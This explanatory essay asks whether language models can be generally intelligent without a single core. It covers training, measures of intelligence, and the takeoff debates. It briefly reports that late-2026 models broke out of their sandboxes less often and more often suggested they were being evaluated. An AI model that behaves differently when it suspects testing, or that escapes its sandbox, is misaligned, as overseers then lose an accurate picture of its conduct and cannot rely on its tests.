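# Can a language model pass as human-level without a core of general intelligence?

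## Language models, general intelligence and the meaning of "human-level"

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous amount of human writing, that produces text and increasingly carries out whole jobs on a computer. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. General intelligence usually means the ability to do well at many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers disagree about whether language models have it. Some hold the threshold view that general competence appears only once a system has a core of general intelligence, a single underlying mechanism that produces competence in any domain. They think language models lack this core, however well they perform. Others hold the gradual view that generality grows as abilities accumulate, and that no single piece is missing. Still others think the models already have whatever general intelligence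 requires.

### How a language model is made

Training begins with predicting text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow a given sequence. These probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers in the model, called weights. After each prediction, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that the human author actually wrote. Rules of grammar and facts of chemistry get into the weights only so far as they improve these predictions, since nobody enters them by hand.

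One number tracks how well the guessing goes. For a passage of N tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t | all the tokens before t)

and the perplexity is e^L. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half every time has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it is as uncertain as someone calling a coin toss. If it gives the correct token one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6 and the perplexity 100.

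The next word in a text is sometimes very hard to guess without relevant knowledge. Guessing the last line of a worked sum takes arithmetic, and finishing a sentence about the boiling point of ethanol takes chemistry. The science writer Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports a strong form of this argument from Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. Agüera y Arcas thinks language is a special task because mastering it opens the way to an open-ended range of others. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues similarly in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He treats prediction and compression as equivalent, since a program that can predict which tokens are likely can give them short codes and so store the text in less space.

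After this first stage, a model continues text rather than answering questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because its data contain many lists of questions. Developers therefore train it further on human preferences. Usually, people read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns from these choices to give every answer a score r, fitted so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Further training then adjusts the language model's weights so that it produces answers with higher scores. This makes the model far more useful, but it also tunes the model to what human judges like, which is a problem if human judges must later assess its intelligence.

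The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem with a known answer, or at code that must pass a set of tests, usually writing out its intermediate steps (a "chain of thought"). A program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of steps that led to success more probable. The reward depends only on the result, so the model can in principle arrive at methods that no author in its training data used. The weakness is that a program can't check many of the things people care about, such as whether an essay is wise.

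How much each stage contributes is disputed, and OpenAI's own figures offer some evidence. The company published the log-perplexity (the L above) of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on the graph although almost three years separate them, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Pachocki concedes part of this. His post includes the caveat,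 listed in Mint's *Explained*, that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly raises what a model can do without changing its perplexity.

This is some evidence against the idea that later training only harnesses what prediction has built, but it does not refute it. An ability could lie unused in the weights until reinforcement learning brings it out, and we can't tell from a loss curve whether that happened or reinforcement learning created the ability. The curve is also weak evidence because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the held-out sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the bend in the graph is an artefact of measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

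### Learning in the weights and learning in the prompt

All three stages make lasting changes to the weights. A model in use can also learn temporarily from its prompt, the text it is given as input. Suppose a user invents a small language, gives the model ten sentences in it with translations, and asks it to translate an eleventh. A good model can often do this, even though the language wasn't in its training data. Its weights don't change. The ten examples affect its output only while they remain in the prompt, so in a new conversation the model can no longer translate the language.

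Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and accepts prompts of up to a million tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Information about anything that happened after June has to reach the model through the prompt. Developers reduce this limitation with a harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory and control of its steps. A harness can save notes from one session and put them into the prompt of the next. It is debatable whether this amounts to what a new employee does in her first year, since the experience changes her, while the notes only add to the model's prompt.

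### Kinds of ability

Psychologists have long distinguished between crystallized and fluid intelligence. Crystallized intelligence is acquired knowledge and skill, which a pharmacist uses when she recalls which two drugs nobody should take together. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve problems for which one has no learned method, as a traveller does when he works out how to use an unfamiliar ticket machine with instructions in a script he cannot read. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adopts ten abilities from research on human testing, including close counterparts of both. It lists general knowledge separately from "on-the-spot reasoning", which it describes as solving new problems without relying only on previously learned habits and schemas.

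Recall and reasoning are fairly easy to tell apart in people, because an examiner can be reasonably sure what a pupil has and has not studied. It is harder to be sure with a language model. A puzzle that looks new to the examiner may closely resemble one in the training data, in which case the model can solve it by recall while appearing to reason. A truly novel task is one that cannot be solved by any method in the training data or a slight variation on one, and it takes some effort to show that a given task qualifies.

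A further distinction is between components and integrated capability. A component is one ability that an examiner can test on its own, such as adding up a restaurant bill. Integrated capability is success on tasks that require choosing several components, combining them and correcting them as the work goes on. Moving to another city, for example, requires reading a lease, keeping a budget and booking a van, and then rearranging all of it when the van company cancels. Someone could pass a test of each skill and still handle the move badly.

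Jaggedness is very uneven performance across tasks that people find similar in difficulty. We would be surprised if an accountant who filed a company's taxes without a mistake could not put six receipts in order of date, because in people these abilities go together. A language model might manage the first task and fail the second, and a developer can even make its abilities more uneven on purpose. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic held back its newest model's gains in certain skills that could speed up AI development, including improving the design of language models. The company says this did not affect the model's ability to carry out coding work, which suggests the skills are at least partly separable. This is weak evidence against a core of general intelligence, since a bright student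 can also be kept ignorant of one subject without becoming worse at the others.

### What "human-level" compares

"Human-level" means matching people on a stated set of tasks, so its meaning depends on which tasks and which people are chosen. Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they scored GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 57% on that standard. They leave out motor skills. They also distinguish AGI from what they call economy-level AI, which would have to master the specialised know-how that people are paid for. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which requires much more than matching one educated person.

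Whether a model counts as human-level can depend on which people it is compared with. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use, told Musser that OpenAI's model Astra did nothing he could not do himself, only faster. That makes the model at best his equal in his own line of work, apart from speed, but it would be far ahead of a randomly chosen adult given the same work. Both comparisons are legitimate, but readers learn very little from a headline that omits which one it relies on.

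Many published scores include no human baseline. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, compiles an Intelligence Index that gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and a general group of knowledge and reasoning questions. Tests with private questions or withheld answers make up 60% of the index, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the firm's page on that model, reports a score of 65. The score ranks the model against other models and is not a percentage of human performance. The same page gives an average of 44 minutes and $26.54 for each task in the index. A fair comparison with people would also have to fix time and money, and specify whether the people may use a search engine.

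A system's level of ability is also separate from its generality. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but very narrow, with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but general. Agüera y Arcas dates the arrival of AGI to those early models because they were general. In this sense of the term, a system can be general and still perform well below human level on nearly every task.

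Knowing whether language models are conscious would not settle whether they have a core of general intelligence. Agüera y Arcas complains that some people who ask about AGI really mean "does it have a soul or is it conscious". Intelligence concerns what a system can do, which can be studied by setting it problems, while consciousness concerns whether the system has any experience. A dog in pain is conscious but cannot do algebra, and many philosophers think a program could do algebra, and everything else, with no experience at all.

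### The best models at the end of 2026

The strongest models now complete long pieces of expert work, though most of the striking examples come from their makers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that the new model (Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards) solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and wrote a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. One of the physics results completed a calculation from 2003 that had been too laborious to finish, and the model did this largely on its own, according to a company statement reported by Help Net Security. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes another trial, in which the model coordinated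 over 1,000 copies of itself or similar agents for eight days and produced a working operating system. According to company figures in Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor by 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work, at under a third of the cost. Yet on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5.2 scores only 51.4% and the leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 53.9%. The best outside assessment of unaided work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with human researchers still in control, The Indian Express reports. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), an Anthropic co-founder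 summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. Outsiders cannot check this closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about such results often conflate three questions: whether a core of general intelligence exists, whether language models have it if it does, and whether an observer could tell from the models' behavior alone. If there is no core, the models cannot have one. Apart from that, the answer to one question does not determine the answers to the others.

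| Does a core exist? | Do the models have it? | Could an observer tell? | What the world would look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Models fail on well-made novel tasks, and the failures give them away |
| Yes | No | No | Acquired knowledge covers the gap on every test anyone thinks to set |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Models succeed on novel tasks in a way that recall cannot explain |
| Yes | Yes | No | The core is there, but jagged results or a poor harness hide it |
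| No | Nothing to have | Yes | Generality grows by degrees, and good tests track its growth |
| No | Nothing to have | No | Observers credit fluent models with a core, or blame failures on its absence |

The second and fourth rows describe opposite facts about the models, but an observer might see much the same mixture of successes and failures in both. A model's failure on a puzzle therefore counts against it having a core only if there is such a thing as a core of general intelligence and a system that had it would have solved the puzzle.

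People also disagree about what counts as a sign of generality. Agüera y Arcas is impressed by the range of tasks a model can take on without direct training. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, thinks a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person and would learn and reason better, so for him a model that needs the whole internet does not qualify. The two could agree on all of a model's test scores and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

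Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's pre-release tests, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to produce text raising the possibility that they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict from tests how the models will behave in real use.

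## What a core of general intelligence could be

People who say that language models lack a core of general intelligence mean different things by it. Some mean a single algorithm. Others mean several ideas that have to work together, a quantity that could be measured from outside the system, or a mechanism that puts a system's other abilities to use. For example, a program might store every published chess opening and recommend a grandmaster's reply in any of them, but be unable to learn a new board game from its rules. Most people would agree that this program lacks general intelligence, but they would disagree about what it lacks and what evidence would show that a better program had it.

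### A single algorithm

Thane Ruthenis takes the threshold view in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023). He thinks a system either has general intelligence or doesn't, and that systems with it work in a qualitatively different way from systems without it. He gives several descriptions of what he regards as the same property. The most concrete is a "heuristics generator", a component that quickly finds good rules of thumb (heuristics) for an unfamiliar environment without much trial and error.

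Ruthenis's best example is tic-tac-toe. Suppose you lost all memory of the game, and someone explained the rules and gave you an hour to think before you played a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects that you would win easily. You might rehearse some games in your head, but he thinks you would first derive a few heuristics from the rules, such as taking the centre square. You can see from the rules alone that the centre is valuable, because four of the eight winning lines pass through it, compared with three through each corner and two through each of the other squares.

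The chess program stores openings that strong players worked out by this sort of reasoning, but it can't do the reasoning itself, so on Ruthenis's view it has no core. He thinks a program that could play a new game might also lack a core, because the game might be so similar to others in its training that blending known strategies would be enough. Inventing a new field of science on request would be proof of a core, but he thinks only a system far beyond human ability could do it.

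Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, also expects a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he offers the human brain as proof that one exists. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units with a similar layered structure. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts from random settings. With this one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, which have little to do with life on the African savannah. A person can also get much better at piloting an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without any redesign of her brain. For Byrnes, general intelligence is the ability to figure out things one doesn't already know. He thinks language models lack the algorithm for this and will never acquire it by getting bigger.

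Byrnes and Ruthenis both describe the core as a single algorithm, but they differ on whether it is learned. Byrnes's core is a learning procedure that a newborn baby already has. Ruthenis's core is a product of learning, which a newborn presumably doesn't have yet. He suspects that it forms once a mind has gathered enough concepts and heuristics, when some component that plans or arbitrates among them becomes able to handle anything. The general outline of how language models are trained is public, so researchers can ask directly whether adjusting weights to predict text and earn rewards is a core in Byrnes's sense. They couldn't find a core like Ruthenis's by reading the training code, and would have to search for it among billions of weights.

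How good is the evidence from the brain? Byrnes argues that the brain's algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in our genome. The genome has about three billion letters, each one of four, which comes to roughly 750 megabytes. This does limit how much of the design can be innate, but 750 megabytes has room for a great many separate tricks. His observation that not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees seems stronger to me than it is sometimes given credit for

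, since it suggests that whatever sets us apart took few changes. Those changes might have added a core, enlarged something that many animals share, or made language possible.

The uniformity of the cortex also hints at a single learning algorithm. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on this "one learning algorithm" hypothesis, traces the idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's discovery of that uniform architecture. But Byrnes admits that nobody knows how the cortex works, and that the dozens of theories about its layers disagree. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely wait years for a sudden breakthrough that someone could have made earlier, though he gives wheels on suitcases as an exception. Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'* describes Flourish, a startup with $500 million in funding that hopes to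 find such an algorithm by studying the brain. This investment shows that serious people find the idea plausible, but it doesn't show that the algorithm exists.

A short program that started from random settings and learned many unrelated subjects from modest experience would be excellent evidence for Byrnes's core. Nobody had built such a program when he wrote, but he guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train it to human level. He also points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, whereas a language model trained on text without grammar would not. The comparison is a little unfair, because the children needed to communicate with each other and the model's training rewards only prediction. Still, it is a sensible kind of test, because it shows whether a system can produce structure that is missing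 from its data.

### Several ideas that have to work together

More than one thing might be missing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says that general intelligence probably "requires several algorithmic ideas". His earlier essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, gives examples of such ideas, including search, probability distributions and gradient descent (the method used to adjust a model's weights during training). He believes, though not very strongly, that we still lack some of the ideas we need.

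Benson-Tilsen is suspicious of anyone who says that we "just need" memory, or continual learning, or self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. Seeing no obvious obstacle to an idea isn't enough to make it work, just as a bridge stands because engineers designed it to carry weight, not because nobody sees why it would fall. He adds that a working example of an idea may be a weak version of it. AlphaZero mastered board games through self-play. Something like self-play also occurs in evolution and in children, but it is much richer than a game against a copy of oneself, so AlphaZero's success doesn't mean that programmers have the full idea.

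On this account, the chess program's failure shows that something is missing, but not what or how much. Adding one missing piece may reveal that another is missing. If the developers added self-play, for example, the program might learn other two-player games by practising them millions of times, but still be unable to learn a game from reading the rules once.

Demski agrees that general intelligence takes several ideas, but he expects them to be easier to find. He argues that researchers can fix one failure after another, because a failed attempt to make a system more capable usually does little harm and they can try again. Whether this works depends on whether each idea is useful on its own. If each one brings some improvement, generality grows by degrees, and Benson-Tilsen's position becomes a version of the gradual view in which much work remains. If the ideas achieve little until all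 of them are in place, they are parts of one mechanism, and the threshold view could still be right. Benson-Tilsen's bridge analogy suggests the latter, since half a bridge carries no traffic. Yet search and gradient descent have both been very useful without the other ideas, which favours Demski. A more direct test would be to remove one idea from a capable system and see whether the system lost a single ability or nearly all of them.

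### A property that one can measure

It is possible to define general intelligence without saying anything about what produces it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter did this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They imagine an agent acting in every environment that a computer could simulate, and add up how well it does:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing each action given everything that has happened so far. An environment μ is a world or game that responds to those actions and gives rewards, which can never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen reference computer. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight, since each extra bit halves the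 weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

The chess program would score a little above zero. It would earn some reward in environments that consist of chess, at least against opponents weak enough to lose after the opening, and almost none in the countless others. The formula doesn't define a point at which an agent becomes general. As a system improved, its score might rise smoothly or jump, and a jump would be evidence for the threshold view. No program can calculate K for every environment, and the weights depend on the choice of reference computer, so researchers can only approximate the score.

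Legg and Hutter's measure also ignores how an agent came by its abilities. An agent whose designer had built in good strategies for a great many simple environments could score well without learning anything. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) tries to exclude such cases. Chollet argues that developers can buy skill at any particular task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone tells us little. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, across a stated range of tasks. For one task and one course of training, the heart of his formula is

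efficiency = GD / (P + E)

GD is generalisation difficulty, the share of an adequate solution that goes beyond the best rule for the training examples. It is 0 if the examples determine the whole solution and approaches 1 if they determine almost none of it. P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system had before training. E stands for experience, the relevant information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. The full definition averages this ratio over the courses of training that bring the system to a required level of skill, then over tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

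Suppose two systems reach the same standard at a new game, with GD = 0.5 and P = 0.1 for both. If the first needs experience of 0.4, its efficiency is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.4) = 1. If the second needs 0.9, its efficiency is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The chess program gets no credit for the openings it has stored, because the examples determine every move and GD is therefore 0. It gets no credit for the new game either, because it never reaches the required standard.

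Chollet built the ARC puzzles on this definition. It suits language models well in one respect, because it counts their vast training text against them wherever that text bears on the task. But P is very hard to estimate for a system trained on most of the internet, and there is no general method for calculating Chollet's quantities, just as there is none for K. Neither definition requires a core. A high value on either would describe performance, as the general factor (g) in human test scores does, and leave open whether one mechanism or many produced it.

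### Something that organises the other abilities

A fourth possibility is that the core is whatever chooses among a system's otherwise ordinary abilities, passes results from one to another and notices when a plan is going wrong. Ruthenis describes something like this when he says that a general intelligence may rely on a learned heuristic, but only when an "outer cognitive loop" has decided that the heuristic suits the job. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* mentions a possible counterpart in the brain. In that theory, the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, act as a kind of central processor that learns to control the cortex.

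If the core is an organiser, a system without one should pass tests of the separate components but fail tasks that require using them together. We can't yet say whether the chess program fits this pattern, because remembering openings is only one component. Suppose testers found that it could also read rules, keep track of pieces and look several moves ahead in chess. If it still couldn't play the new game, a missing organiser would be a good explanation. If it couldn't look ahead at all, it would lack a component the game requires, so we couldn't tell from its failure whether it had an organiser.

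A harness complicates the test. Suppose ordinary software prompts the model to read the rules, list the legal moves, look ahead and check the result, and the model then plays well. The organiser may be simple and separate from the model, or the harness's designer may have done the organising herself by working out in advance which steps a board game requires. To find out which, one would have to use the same harness on tasks she had not anticipated.

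### Is generality all or nothing?

The four candidates leave open whether a core would arrive all at once. Ruthenis's main reason for thinking so is an analogy with computers. A machine is Turing-complete if it can run any program that any computer can run, given enough memory and time. Having this property makes a real difference. A machine with only a fixed number of internal states can't reliably check whether the brackets in a formula match, because it loses count if the nesting is deep enough. A Turing-complete machine can do this, and can also simulate every other computer. Put together from his post and the discussion below it, the argument runs roughly like this:

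1. Some important capabilities are all-or-nothing. Turing-completeness is one of them, since a system that falls just short cannot do what a complete system can.
2. Human thought is Turing-complete. People can model any mathematical object, and pen and paper help when their memory runs out.
3. Mathematics can describe everything in the world, so there is nothing that people are in principle unable to understand.
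4. A generally capable agent lives in a world too big to fit in its mind, so it has to use simplified models. It can't know in advance what these will be like, because particles, cells and markets all follow different rules. It must therefore be able to model anything, as people can.
5. General intelligence is a planning algorithm that can use any model such a mind constructs. It requires Turing-completeness, so it is all-or-nothing too.

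The first premise is true of Turing-completeness, but even in computing there are intermediate levels below the threshold. A machine with a fixed set of states and a single stack for notes can match brackets to any depth, but it isn't Turing-complete. The second premise has to be read loosely, because no brain or computer has unlimited memory. Ruthenis treats this as only a limit of quantity, which seems fair, but by the same standard an ordinary laptop qualifies. The fourth is plausible only because it concerns "generally capable" agents. A rat also lives in a world far bigger than its mind, and it gets by without being able to model markets.

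A commenter on the post made the more damaging objection that the threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110, for example, is a row of black and white cells that changes in steps. At each step, a cell becomes white if it and both its neighbours are black, if all three are white, or if only the left neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes black. These rules are enough for Turing-completeness. Once a machine has crossed the threshold, the commenter argued, further gains come mostly from more memory and better programs, and neither has a single threshold. If minds are similar, many animals and some neural networks of the 1990s may already have crossed the threshold, so it would be real but wouldn't explain the difference between a rat and a physicist.

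Ruthenis replied that if general intelligence required so little, the AI researchers of the last century, who wrote explicit rules by hand, would have found it. He thinks the algorithm only becomes useful when it can work on a complicated model of the world and many heuristics. The commenter answered that a low threshold doesn't make good programs easy to find, just as Rule 110 doesn't make it easy to write a spreadsheet in black and white cells. The commenter also thought the older methods had worked, since they gave us proof assistants, planning algorithms and computer algebra.

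Ruthenis then specified that general intelligence is a planning algorithm that can immediately use any new concept the mind constructs, not Turing-completeness itself. He contrasted an animal, which learns what a strange fruit is and whether it is good by eating it, with a person, who can learn a game from a description and plan how to win before playing. The commenter objected that animals have no language in which anyone could describe a game to them, so the comparison doesn't isolate a difference in planning. The commenter also brought up AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its world. AIXI has both of Ruthenis's ingredients, but practical approximations to it have not brought the leap in performance that his theory seems to predict.

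Ruthenis's revised position answers the objection that the threshold is low, but it weakens the analogy with Turing-completeness. Even if a planner requires Turing-completeness, it doesn't follow that all planners above that threshold are equally general. A very simple planner can accept any model it can simulate, try every possible sequence of actions, and pick the best. With ten options at each step and twenty steps to plan, there are 10^20 sequences, and checking a billion of them a second would take about 3,000 years. So if generality only means being able to accept any model, it is all-or-nothing but easy to achieve. If it means finding good plans quickly, as "heuristics generator" implies, it looks like a matter of degree, unless some discovery makes planning efficient in every domain at once. Such a discovery is possible, but the theory of computation gives no reason to expect it.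 The analogy then serves only as an example of a capability with a sharp threshold. Benson-Tilsen makes the related point that the concept settles little, since any AGI will be a computer program and the space of computer programs is enormous.

### The view that there is no core

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic statement of this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He describes the mind as a large collection of "agents", each doing something too simple to require intelligence. An agent for building towers out of blocks activates others that start the tower, add to it and stop building. Adding a block activates agents that find one, pick it up and put it in place, though none of them understands towers. Minsky thought that intelligence comes from the great variety of these agents and the ways they are connected, not from a single principle.

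Minsky's theory does include organisers, or managers. He credits his colleague Seymour Papert with the idea that some of the most important steps in a child's development come from new ways of managing skills she already has. He disagrees with people who believe in an organising core about how many managers there are. Minsky would be right if block towers, conversation and money each had their own managers, which learned and failed separately, and wrong if one manager handled all three.

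Evolutionary psychologists have reached a similar view from biology. Tooby (2023), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, writes that evolution has filled the human mind with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics". This supports the existence of a great deal of specialised machinery, but a brain could have that and a general learning algorithm as well. Ruthenis's commenter draws support from the history of AI, noting that people once thought logic, planning, strategy games, language and art each required some core of generality, and that engineers then managed them without one. This should make us distrust confident claims about which tasks need a core. It less clearly shows that there is no core, since a single language model now does several of these tasks after broadly similar training in each.

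People who deny that there is a core still have to explain why humans can do so much more than other animals. The commenter credits language and culture, which let people pool what they learn and build on it over generations. Ruthenis replies that language depends on the core. He also argues that if human understanding were not fully general, we would often find animals doing things whose purpose we could never work out, and we don't. The commenter thinks that much of nature was incomprehensible to us at first, and that we came to understand it through centuries of accumulated work. Early humans had brains of modern size for thousands of years before they built civilisations, which fits the cultural explanation well. But Ruthenis also accounts for this fact, because he thinks a mind may take a long time to grow into a core it already has.

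On Minsky's view, the chess program lacks many separate skills, such as reading rules, keeping track of unfamiliar pieces and guessing what an opponent wants. Developers could add these one at a time. The program would probably learn games similar to chess first and card games much later, and there would be no point at which it suddenly became able to learn any game.

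## Whether anything useful works before the core is found

If Minsky is right, developers can keep adding skills to a program and it will gradually become more general. On the threshold view, they will end up with a large collection of skills that fails at the first job nobody prepared it for. The argument for expecting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human generality rests on one mechanism.
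2. Partial versions of that mechanism yield little.
3. No collection of components can replace it.
4. So a system without the mechanism will not function as a general thinker.

The argument rules out only a machine that could take on any intellectual job, including unfamiliar ones, without the core. It allows for useful machines that lack the core, such as a pocket calculator. Human generality is offered as evidence that the core exists. If it doesn't exist, the other two premises don't apply to anything.

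### A few deep insights or a great deal of knowledge

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011 about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world within weeks. The answer depended largely on how many ideas separated the programs of the time from a general intelligence. MIRI published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

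Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were needed, and that perhaps only one or two really mattered. He expected them to concern how a mind is organised (its architecture) rather than what it knows (its content). Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, and that a mind's power comes mostly from content and computing power. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), his summary after the live debate, Hanson points out that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. He adds that ideas that help with everything are rare, and that intelligence covers practically every mental task. Yudkowsky offered the invention of science as a counterexample, since it brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson answered that science became possible when enough people were communicating with one another, without any change to their brains.

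They also disagreed about Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts about the world by hand, which a program then combines in long chains of reasoning. Hanson thought it was promising. Yudkowsky proposed testing any such system by replacing every English word in it with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play as before. He thought Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but it would know nothing about the world. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of how the two men's predictions turned out, clearly sides with Yudkowsky on this point. Cyc's owner says it has 25 million axioms, but language models built without anything from Cyc do far more.

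Yudkowsky did worse on computing power. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. Nobody has refuted this, because it was an estimate of what a very good design could do. But the next decade would have surprised anyone who relied on it, since much of the progress came from running old methods on far more hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the 2012 boom, mattered mainly because its creators wrote it to run on graphics cards, which let them train a much bigger network in a week.

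The evidence on whether AI needs accumulated human knowledge is mixed. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that accumulated human knowledge matters little compared with the right architecture. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without such knowledge. DeepMind's later program for the strategy game StarCraft II needed human games to get started, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written.

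Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented on the review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. He thought the success of very general architectures was an obvious point for Yudkowsky, and the importance of computing power and huge investments an obvious point for Hanson. Another commenter went further and said that on Hanson's view deep learning shouldn't have worked at all, because each skill should have required its own engineering.

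Cyc is the most useful case for the threshold argument. It was a serious attempt to assemble general intelligence from pieces, and its failure gives some support to the premise that no collection of pieces can replace a core. But its pieces were facts that people had typed in, and it had no good way of acquiring more, so it did not test whether a collection of components that learn for themselves could replace a core.

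### Does a slightly worse version always come first?

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, disputed the premise that partial versions yield little. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build it first. If a slightly worse AI is almost as useful, the world will change a great deal before anyone builds the full version. Specifically, he predicted that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling currently takes about 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

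Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay in an online conversation. Yudkowsky granted that there is nearly always a precursor of some kind, but denied that it has nearly the same effect. For example, physicists had an almost critical nuclear pile an hour before they had the first critical one. If each splitting atom causes an average of 0.99 others to split, one split leads to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total, and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.01 others to split, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it, even though the second pile is only about 2% better than the first. Yudkowsky thinks minds could be similar, so that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have much less than 95% of the ability.

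In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano replied that innovations usually start out small and bad. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, another of Yudkowsky's examples, had to become much better before it mattered, and by then many people were working on aeroplanes and progress was more predictable. Christiano expects big jumps mainly in areas that few people work on. In translation, image recognition and self-driving cars, he saw only "a long slog".

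Yudkowsky regarded AlphaGo, which beat a top professional Go player in 2016, as a break from the trend. Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year (a player with a 200-point lead wins about three games in four). AlphaGo's strongest successor was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in roughly five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano then made some corrections, including one for extra hardware, and his best guess was ten years, up from the five he had first given. Even by his figures, Go programs improved suddenly. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so this shows that one ability can jump, not that general ability does.

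The two also disagreed about why GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had so few applications. Yudkowsky compared it to a car that drives itself well in 99% of situations and is almost worthless economically. Christiano thought the main trouble was that GPT-3 was "still really dumb", and that such systems would become more useful as they became less dumb. Events since then have favoured Christiano. Language models still make mistakes that no competent person would make, but companies pay for them to write code and do office work. This is good evidence against the premise only if the models lack a core, because the usefulness of models that have one isn't evidence about partial versions.

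### From apes to humans

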